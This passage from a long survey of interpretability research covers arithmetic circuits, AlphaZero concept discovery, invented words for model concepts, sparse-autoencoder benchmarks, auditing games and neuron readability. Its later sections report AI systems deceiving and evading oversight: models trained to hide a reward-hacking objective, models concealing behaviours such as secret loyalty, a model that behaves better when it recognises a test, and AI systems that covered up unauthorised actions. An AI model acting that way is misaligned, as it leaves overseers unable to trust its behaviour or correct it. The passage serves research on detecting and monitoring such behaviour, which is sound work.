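This test covers only what a feature represents, not how the model uses it. A number's size and last digit might explain nearly all of how a model represents it, but how the model adds numbers could still be a surprise.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They found that the models represent a number a as a position on a line and on four circles. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so the representation is a mixture of nine quantities:

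a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix. The circle with T = 10 works like a dial with ten positions, 36° apart, on which 6, 16 and 26 share a position. To add 36 and 59 on this dial, start at 216° (6 × 36°) and turn by 324° (9 × 36°). The total is 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. The same method on the dial with T = 100 gives 95.

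The model stores cosines and sines rather than angles, so it can't simply add two angles. It would need something like a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 216° and 324°, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180°.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers' helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into the answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers patched a fitted version of a number's activation into a run on a different sum and measured how much this raised the score of the original sum's answer. At the best layer, the full original activation raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted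 to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the flexibility of the fit alone doesn't explain the result.

This is good evidence that the models use circular representations of numbers to add. The evidence for the trigonometric formula is weaker, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They also accept that the formula may be one of several methods a model uses at once. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. On integer division, multiplication and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue that models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb in single neurons, though a neuron that reads one of these circular representations might look like such a rule.

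The discovery is that models trained on ordinary text seem to have learned the "Clock" algorithm. None of the mathematics is new, and Nanda and colleagues had already described the algorithm in 2023, in small transformers trained only to add numbers that wrap around like hours.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters did not know

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

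They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, since the better move there probably depends on something the program learned late. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose in its search with worse ones it had considered. They looked for a direction v that gives the chosen continuation a higher score at every step, using as little total weight as possible:

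minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, with v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(worse) at every step

Here z is the list of activations at one step. Suppose there are two steps with three activations each. The chosen continuation gives (3, 1, 4) and then (4, 2, 4), and a worse one gives (2, 1, 5) and then (2, 3, 4). Only the first activation is higher for the chosen continuation at both steps, so the direction (1, 0, 0) separates the two continuations. For concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

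Many directions found this way will be familiar concepts or will fit only one position, so the researchers used two filters.

The first test was whether another program could learn the concept. The researchers collected other positions in which the same direction separated good continuations from bad ones. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Training on the concept's positions improved the earlier version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

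The second was novelty. The researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

Suppose the concept is (0.6, 0.8), the main direction in human games is (1, 0), and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). Using one direction from each, the squared error is 0.64 for human games and 0.36 for AlphaZero's, so the novelty score is the difference, 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the candidates left after the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

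This resembles the added-value test, with human games in place of a list of known variables, but it has a bias. The concepts came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games may fit them better even when the concepts are familiar to people. The score also measures what appears in human games, which can differ from what people know, since a grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

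The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
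| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%, improving on 8 of the 13 concepts, staying the same on 3 and getting worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as a separate observation, that mix of gains, ties and losses, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, can't give a standard error below about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors instead of seven, which is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker.

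The grandmasters' improvement could also have other explanations. Puzzles vary in difficulty, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The study had no comparison group for the grandmasters, although it did compare the student programs with programs trained on random positions. Adding a group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would show how much of the improvement depends on the particular concepts.

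One of the puzzles suggests what the grandmasters may have learned. A grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still have the better game. On this concept, one grandmaster went from 0 of 4 correct to 2 of 4.

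Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues say that the combination was new, and they count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge. They concede that it isn't obvious what the example positions for this concept have in common. The study is fairly good evidence that researchers can use AlphaZero's activations to pick out lessons for the best players in the world. It is less clear whether those lessons contain concepts new to people or new combinations of familiar ideas.

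### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters could learn from examples, but researchers need a name for a concept to discuss it easily. Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, and two colleagues argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) that researchers should invent words. Their premise is that people and machines categorize the world differently, so an existing word will usually fit a machine's concept badly.

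One example is a single neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, whose activation rose and fell with the sentiment of a text. People called it the "sentiment neuron", which suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment. A new word, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, would remind people that the two concepts probably differ in ways nobody has worked out.

One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words could express any concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that long descriptions are awkward to use and hard to combine. Without the word "house", for example, there would be no "houseboat" or "courthouse". Another objection is that better models will come to share our concepts. They reply that models with superhuman abilities will probably have more concepts that we lack. Their first reply is about convenience and doesn't show that unfamiliar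 concepts are common. A new word can also make a familiar concept look like a discovery, so new words need the added-value test as much as any other label.

They demonstrate the idea by adding a new word to a model's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. The rest of the model stays fixed, so its behaviour changes only when someone uses the word. One of the new words meant "varied". When they repeatedly asked Google's Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always picked 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. With the new word in the prompt, the guesses varied much more.

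Variety is a human concept, though. Only one of their experiments tried to capture a concept of the model's own. They trained a new word on the answers Gemma rated highest and lowest, so that it would stand for Gemma's standard of a good answer. Requests for "extremely good" answers, using the new word, produced effusive ones that Gemma rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. Requests for "extremely not good" answers produced ones that averaged 3.2, and the example given is a refusal to provide a recipe for tiramisu. The difference is small, but it hints at how Gemma's ratings work, since refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers.

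Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. They measured how much of the gap each word closed between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

The average was 92%, ranging from 36% for long answers to 105% for short ones. They also asked the model what its new words meant, then tested each definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the word, which they call plug-in evaluation. The definitions closed 83% of the gap on average, although the model had never seen a definition in training.

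Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word to make a Google model answer in one sentence, then asked the model for synonyms. Its list included "lack". The prompt "Give me a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is about 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, it reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects the models in a way that people would not expect.

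"Lack" here is an alien-sounding name for brevity, a concept the researchers had put in themselves. The plug-in test shows that a description has the intended effect, but it doesn't show whether the concept is new.

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025), new words controlled a model's behaviour better than a common low-compute retraining method did, given the same data and settings. When asked about a new word, the model sometimes invented more words. People can't tell from reading an invented word whether it means anything to the model, so plug-in evaluation would be one of the few ways to check.

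### The bias towards concepts with names

The opposite mistake is to miss an unfamiliar concept because its label uses familiar words. People and language models have to describe features with the words available, and Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts. Features that are easy to describe then score better on common tests.

Suppose a feature responds to decisions that can't be undone. Of 100 excerpts that activate it, 80 are legal texts such as wills and contracts, and the other 20 are about surgery, demolition and chess. A describer calls it "legal documents". If only 2 of 100 excerpts that don't activate it are legal texts, that description has a balanced accuracy of (0.80 + 0.98)/2, or 0.89. Most researchers would accept it and treat the other 20 excerpts as noise. People have words for irreversible decisions, so this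 mistake is easy to correct once someone looks at those 20 excerpts together. Without such words, people might never notice that the excerpts belong together. Likewise, the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars may have two meanings or one that nobody has named.

Researchers can also miss unfamiliar concepts by searching only for familiar ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) searched a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level for human concepts such as control of the centre. They detected these with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They interpret the drop as a drift towards "alien" representations, but the deeper layers might instead hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to detect, or drop them once they are no longer needed. The result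 shows that a list of human concepts describes the deeper layers poorly, but it doesn't identify a better description.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that researchers are biased towards finding human-like concepts, but they do not measure how often this bias leads to a wrong label. One could measure this by training a small model on an artificial rule that has no short name, then checking whether automatic descriptions match the rule or substitute a familiar concept.

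A feature that nobody can describe may be an accident of training the autoencoder rather than a new concept, and even random networks produce features that look meaningful. The chess study tested whether a learner who sees examples does better on new cases, which doesn't require a name for the concept. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by showing people excerpts that activate a feature and asking them to predict its activity on other excerpts, with random directions for comparison.

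This is harder outside chess, where AlphaZero could supply both the puzzles and the answers. In a book excerpt summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the journalist Grace Huckins points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists would probably also be dissatisfied with a method they could use but not fully explain to their colleagues.

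## Whether interpretability tools help with practical tasks

In the chess study, researchers judged concepts by whether grandmasters solved more puzzles after learning them. Researchers can judge interpretability tools similarly, by checking whether the tools do better than simpler methods on a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests or finding a hidden goal.

### Performance as a test of understanding

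Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). At first, it measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations in an interpretable way. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that the team learned little in the first half of 2024. Nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be for the features to be useful. The team learned more once it began asking what it could do with SAEs.

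The argument for practical tests is that researchers fool themselves easily, and a task with a right answer makes this harder. Someone who has found how a model represents harmful requests should be able to use that knowledge to catch them. Their method has to be compared with simple ones, since catching 90% of harmful requests is unimpressive if a list of keywords catches 95%. Choosing the task in advance also helps. If two methods are equally good, each will do better than the other about half the time, so a researcher who tries 20 tasks can expect about ten wins to report.

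One objection is that a tool can be useful without explaining anything. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can help control a model even when the account of its mechanism is wrong. An explanation can also be correct but have no obvious practical use. For example, knowing that GPT-J adds numbers with circular representations doesn't help people do addition. Some understanding may become useful only much later, and critics of DeepMind's approach doubt that Newton could have predicted the uses of mechanics.

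These objections are right about what a practical test can show, but a failure still counts against an explanation that predicted success. Suppose someone argues that SAE features are the model's real concepts, and that a classifier built from them should therefore perform better on unfamiliar texts. If it performs worse, that is evidence against the argument. Failure at a task the explanation has no bearing on is much weaker evidence.

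### AxBench

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared ways of detecting concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and steering the models towards them. The concepts came from descriptions of SAE features, 500 for each of two layers in each model. A language model wrote example texts, with instructions to bring in the concept without copying words from its definition, even if the result was not fully coherent.

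In the detection task, each method gives every text a number for how strongly the concept is present. The score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher number than a text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the steering task, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. Another language model rates the presence of the concept (c), how well the response follows the instruction (i) and its fluency (f), each from 0 to 2. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

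score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or zero if any rating is zero

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but ratings of 2, 0 and 2 give zero, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat the concept and ignore the question.

The simplest method that uses activations is difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. If the averages are (1, 1) and (3, 1), the direction is (2, 0). LoRA is a cheap form of retraining that learns small additions to the model's weights. These are average scores over both models and both layers:

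| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples, instead of trusting its description, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. The descriptions were therefore a large part of the problem, which fits the evidence that they often miss what a feature responds to. But counting words, which doesn't involve looking inside a model, scored 0.914, so the better SAE result gives little reason to think this task needs interpretability.

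Labelled examples did not help with steering. Difference-in-means, the best detector in the table, steered poorly, so being able to read a concept from a direction is weak evidence that the direction can be used to control the model. Prompting did better on the larger model, while LoRA did slightly worse.

Prompting is very well suited to bringing a topic into an answer. It would be less help in stopping a model from suspecting that it is being tested, because telling it "this is not a test" may have the opposite effect. The benchmark is good evidence that SAEs were a bad choice for the job they were often advertised for at the time, but other jobs need their own comparisons.

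### Results that revise AxBench

A feature can respond to a concept without having much effect on the model's output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) filtered out features that had little of the expected effect on the output, which made steering with SAEs two to three times as effective.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They used labelled data to select and describe SAE features, and came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench. When they selected features using only the interpretability-based parts of their procedure, the features were still surprisingly good at causing what their labels described. They also found that good steering may not require very sparse features.

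The original comparison seems to have made SAEs look worse than they are. However, the rebuttal's method needs labels to pick the right features, and part of the appeal of SAEs was that they find features without labels. LoRA was also well behind prompting in the original results, so a method that comes close to LoRA may still perform worse than a well-written prompt.

Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss another benchmark, CLaS-Bench, which tests whether researchers can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language while staying relevant. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 when applied to the original activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE features. But the available layers differed between the two versions, and the best results came from layer 20 for the original activations and layer 25 for the SAE. The result favours the simpler procedure as a whole but does not show that the SAE features themselves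 caused the gap.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

DeepMind's team had predicted that a classifier using a few interpretable features would be more robust than an ordinary probe. Its 2025 post *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) tested this prediction on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The researchers trained each classifier on one collection of requests and also tested it on unfamiliar ones, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules.

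- A linear probe on the original activations did very well on both familiar and unfamiliar requests.
- A probe using one SAE feature could not even fit the training data.
- With about 20 features, a probe did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.
- Training an SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

This result is especially damaging because the SAE probe should have had an advantage on unfamiliar requests. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on those requests, so the reconstructions apparently lacked some of the information that the original probe used.

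What an SAE throws away can also distort experiments that edit a feature. In the worked example from the first section, the activation was (1.2, 1.6, 1.0) and the SAE's copy was (1.17, 1.56, 0.95). Suppose a researcher switches off feature B. Putting the edited copy into the model gives (1.17, 1.56, 0), which includes the SAE's mistakes as well as the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the part that the SAE failed to copy, (0.03, 0.04, 0.05), and adding it back:

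new activation = old activation + directions × (new feature values − old feature values)

This gives (1.2, 1.6, 0.05), which differs from the original only by the edit. Without this correction, an SAE may lose a comparison because of its copying errors.

A weak baseline can also make interpretability tools look more useful than they are. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with other classifiers on 113 datasets, under conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. They tested whether someone who could already choose among several ordinary methods would do better with SAE probes as an extra option, rather than counting wins on single datasets. They found no consistent improvement. SAE probes had looked better when they could combine information from many tokens, but much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers gave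 ordinary probes a good way to do the same.

The wording of a prompt can make a method look more useful than it is. In one study that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, a method for Gemma 2 2B improved the classification of film reviews by 37.2 points with one prompt template and by 3.0 with another. Another method repairs a model's wrong answers by editing SAE features, but it uses the known correct answer to find the edit. This shows that the correct answer can be recovered, but not that the method could correct mistakes in practice, when the answer isn't known.

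According to Nanda, SAEs perform worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but are "actually pretty great" when researchers don't know what is going on in a model and need ideas. This distinction accounts for most of the results above. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a well-tuned probe for a known property and with directions in the original activations for steering, and considering an SAE when one set of features can be used to answer many questions.

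Someone who doesn't know what to look for in a model can learn a lot by browsing a list of its features, much as a reader can learn what a book covers by browsing its index. If they already know what they want, they can search for it directly. The value of the ideas that come from browsing is harder to measure than the accuracy of a classifier, and auditing games are the best-known attempt to measure it.

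### Auditing games

In an auditing game, some researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and others try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and to hide its reasons.

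The model also exploited flaws it had only read about. This suggests it had learned something like a general objective, not just a list of bad behaviors.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could study its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read responses through an API, and it failed to find the objective, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety papers.

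This is weaker evidence for internal tools than it looks, because the three successful teams also had access to the training data and might have succeeded without examining any activations. Four teams is also a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the API team.

The researchers then compared eight techniques themselves, this time knowing the answer. Analysing the training data and analysing SAE features were the most effective. Searching for keywords worked only for someone who already knew what to look for, which is a serious problem in a real audit. Having the model play characters other than the assistant also worked well, and it required no access to the model's internals. These characters share the assistant's knowledge but may be less likely to conceal it.

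SAEs helped with the kind of open-ended problem Nanda recommends them for. But *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that the invented documents make the cause easier to find than it would be in a real model, where an unwanted goal might come from many scattered influences. Anyone who finds a document about flaws in reward models has almost identified the cause.

### The 2026 follow-ups

Newer games replace the human teams with AI agents, so researchers can repeat an audit many times and change only the tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. An investigator agent examined each model with different sets of tools.

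Tools that read activations sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that use another language model to write varied prompts and collect the responses. Some tools produced good evidence when tested separately but didn't improve the agent's final answers, so an accurate tool isn't necessarily useful. An agent may not know when to use a tool, or may miss the important result among many misleading ones. People doing audits could have the same difficulty.

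Natural language autoencoders have done better. In the audit of the misaligned Haiku 3.5, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents given the autoencoders' descriptions outperformed the baselines. The agents succeeded without the training data, which removes the main confound in the 2025 game, but the verbaliser may already have contained information about the planted motive.

The two results are compatible. In the first, which covers many kinds of behaviour, well-designed prompts are hard to beat. The second concerns one misaligned model and a newer tool. Neither supports a general claim that audits need access to activations, though the second is a good reason to include such tools when available.

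### What internal tools added to reading outputs

The clearest practical success used a simple tool. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the model misbehaved 0% of the time. But it had also become much better at recognising tests. According to Nanda, researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and those on a prompt about a real user, then subtracted it from the model's activations while it worked. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

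Someone reading the outputs could see that the model sometimes mentioned being tested, but not how it would behave if it didn't suspect a test. Subtracting the direction gave at least a rough answer. The natural control is to subtract random directions of the same size. Nanda stresses that years of work on reverse-engineering models contributed almost nothing to this result.

Text readouts can also reveal suspicion that the model does not mention. Anthropic describes a test that gives Claude the opportunity to blackmail someone. When Claude chose not to and wrote nothing about a test, descriptions of its activations still contained statements like "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Without these descriptions, researchers might have found the good behaviour reassuring.

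Researchers still need to confirm descriptions like that with another method. Many of the other advantages of internal tools have turned out to be smaller than they first seemed. For example, a prompting trick did better than activation oracles on one of three secret-keeping tasks. Internal tools seem most useful when the model's outputs leave out something that affects its behaviour.

### The pragmatic programme

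In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues on DeepMind's team made a general case for working this way in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well. Under their method, researchers start with a distant goal, such as preventing future models from behaving differently when tested. They then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. A proxy is good enough if success on it would make them believe they had come closer to the goal.

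*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning first, and designing something more complicated only when these fail. This would have saved some of the work on SAEs, since a linear probe is far easier to train than an SAE with thousands of features.

The programme still allows research driven by curiosity. Nanda suggests exploring a promising setting for about two weeks, then looking for a task that can test whether the discovery is real and useful. The programme also includes work that doesn't use activations. For example, if a model put a security hole into important monitoring code, someone would need to work out whether it was confused or doing it deliberately. People with experience of explaining models should be good at this, even if the best evidence comes from rewriting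 prompts.

### The case for full reverse engineering

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that judging interpretability by its results on practical tasks will drive out research aimed at understanding. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, yet the work has to beat methods that don't require it. On this view, projects will survive if they beat those methods, whether or not they explain anything. The critique recommends that researchers commit either to understanding models or to improving task performance.

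The objection describes a real incentive, but a team that cares about preventing harm has good reason to prefer the method that needs fewer resources when both work equally well. The objection is stronger for problems that no current task resembles. Proxy tasks must use today's models, and a method that performs best on those models may fail on a future model that deliberately hides its reasoning.

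Leo Gao of OpenAI makes a more positive case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Two explanations can predict the same behaviour. For example, a model might behave well because it has good aims or because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Its outputs may not show which explanation is right, but knowledge of the mechanism could. Gao also thinks reverse engineering has its own measure of progress, which is whether researchers are finding smaller circuits that still account for the behaviour when they ablate everything else.

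That measure is better than reconstruction error, but it has the weaknesses described earlier. Several different circuits can pass the same test, and a circuit can be small and accurate without anyone knowing what it computes. The ambitious programme also needs to explain a model almost completely before it can show that the model contains no deception, which is its most valuable promise. Nanda considers that aim too narrow to guide the whole field. DeepMind's team says that the programme's larger goals still seem far away and that more researchers should work on problems that produce results sooner, but it does not say that the ambitious work is useless or should stop.

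Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much time is left before dangerous models arrive. A method that might succeed in fifteen years is of little use if those models are a few years away, but giving up on deeper understanding could be a serious mistake if there is more time, or if simple methods stop working as models improve. The comparisons with SAEs can't settle this, because they tested only one tool for reverse engineering and so can't show whether reverse engineering is possible.

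### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had been the best-known supporter of the ambitious programme. Jack Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that its interpretability team had also changed direction. The team's main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully by dividing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

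The change came partly because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and partly because Anthropic has more immediate problems to explain. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation led to the decision. Lindsey regards these as natural questions for interpretability.

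The update also explains why reading outputs may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading outputs is a simple baseline that has beaten many tools for examining model internals. It could now get worse, which would make those tools more valuable even if they did not improve.

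Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly, although such monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still be worth running as a second one, depending on which cases they catch. Suppose a monitor that reads outputs catches 80 of 100 harmful actions, and a monitor that reads activations catches 50. If all 50 are among the first 80, the second monitor adds nothing. If 15 of them are among the 20 that the first monitor missed, the two together catch 95. The value of adding the activation monitor therefore depends on how many extra cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises, and testing it alone would not show how many of its catches are extra.

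## The 2026 claim that most neurons are readable

On 15 October 2026, seven weeks before Anthropic's interpretability team announced its change of direction, Nick Cammarata published a 26,000-word essay arguing that understanding a whole network may be much easier than people thought. Cammarata is a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, and earlier worked on some of the studies that convinced the field that single neurons are hopeless to study. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presents these claims as a working hypothesis:

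- Researchers misread the best-known examples of neurons with unrelated meanings.
- Superposition was the wrong explanation for those examples.
- About 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main job.
- Researchers can therefore study a network's own neurons, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that researchers observe polysemanticity, and that superposition is one explanation of it. Suppose a model has two neurons and two features. The first feature gives the neurons activations of 0.8 and 0.6, and the second gives them −0.6 and 0.8. Each neuron responds to both features, but there is no superposition, because the features are at right angles and there are enough neurons for both. Disproving superposition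 would therefore not make these neurons readable.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars is number 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers used in many experiments. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. *推翻一切！* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), reports that foxes' pointed faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from fireboats also activate it. Round things, such as balls and wheels, push its activation in the opposite direction.

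The earlier mistake came partly from a technique called feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image step by step to make a neuron as active as possible. Because InceptionV1's training photographs included many cats and dogs, the adjustments could raise a neuron's activation by adding whiskers and fur that had little to do with its function. Cammarata's team made the artificial images follow the same paths through the network as real photographs, and also looked at what suppresses each neuron.

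The V-shape explanation is better than one that only links cats with cars, because it also covers foxes and fireboats. But it could still be too broad. A stricter test would be to show the network many other V shapes, such as open books and folded collars, and count how many fail to activate the neuron.

Cammarata also reconsidered the example that introduced superposition to many researchers. In 2020, Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues described a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, which helps the network recognise both dogs and cars.

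These are only two examples, but Cammarata has broader evidence from the same model. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The model size and training data stayed the same, so a simple shortage of neurons can't explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret. Part of the change may come from better tools, though, since the new methods also make the original network look more readable.

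In another experiment, Cammarata made neurons scarce by cutting one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. That layer has no residual stream around it, so information could not bypass the 10 neurons. Each neuron came to cover a broader but sensible category. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If the network had dealt with the shortage by packing unrelated things together, these neurons should have been unreadable.

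This is good evidence that a shortage does not always produce arbitrary mixtures, but weaker evidence against superposition in language models. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features overlapped only when they were rare. Curves are common in photographs, whereas many facts in a language model matter for only a tiny share of texts.

Results from another image model count against the claim. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an older classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has an old architecture, but that would mean readable neurons depend on a good architecture,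 and researchers would have to check for them in each new kind of model.

### How a neuron grows offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to a process the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts with one pattern and grows offshoots, which then grow offshoots of their own. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated meanings.

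This explanation is risky because people can connect almost anything in a few steps. Leiphone describes a neuron whose responses start with yellow rapeseed flowers, spread to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and end with broccoli. Each step makes some sense, but a clever reader could also connect rapeseed to broccoli through vegetables, or to tractors through farms. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns even in most sets of sentences selected using random directions.

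Training records make the explanation much easier to test. If "diy" appears before "do it yourself" and helps the neuron learn it, the connection has a real history. Cammarata says that this holds wherever the team has looked, including in the least readable neurons of a retrained InceptionV1. A useful control would be to shuffle the final stages among different neurons and ask judges who don't know the true histories to pick the right one. If the judges found invented histories just as convincing, their sense that an offshoot is "reasonable" would be little evidence that the connection is real.

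Even with a correct history of the neuron, we may not know what it does now. Two neurons that developed from the same pattern can affect the model's answers differently, just as two English words can share a Latin root and mean different things.

### Two poles in a SwiGLU neuron

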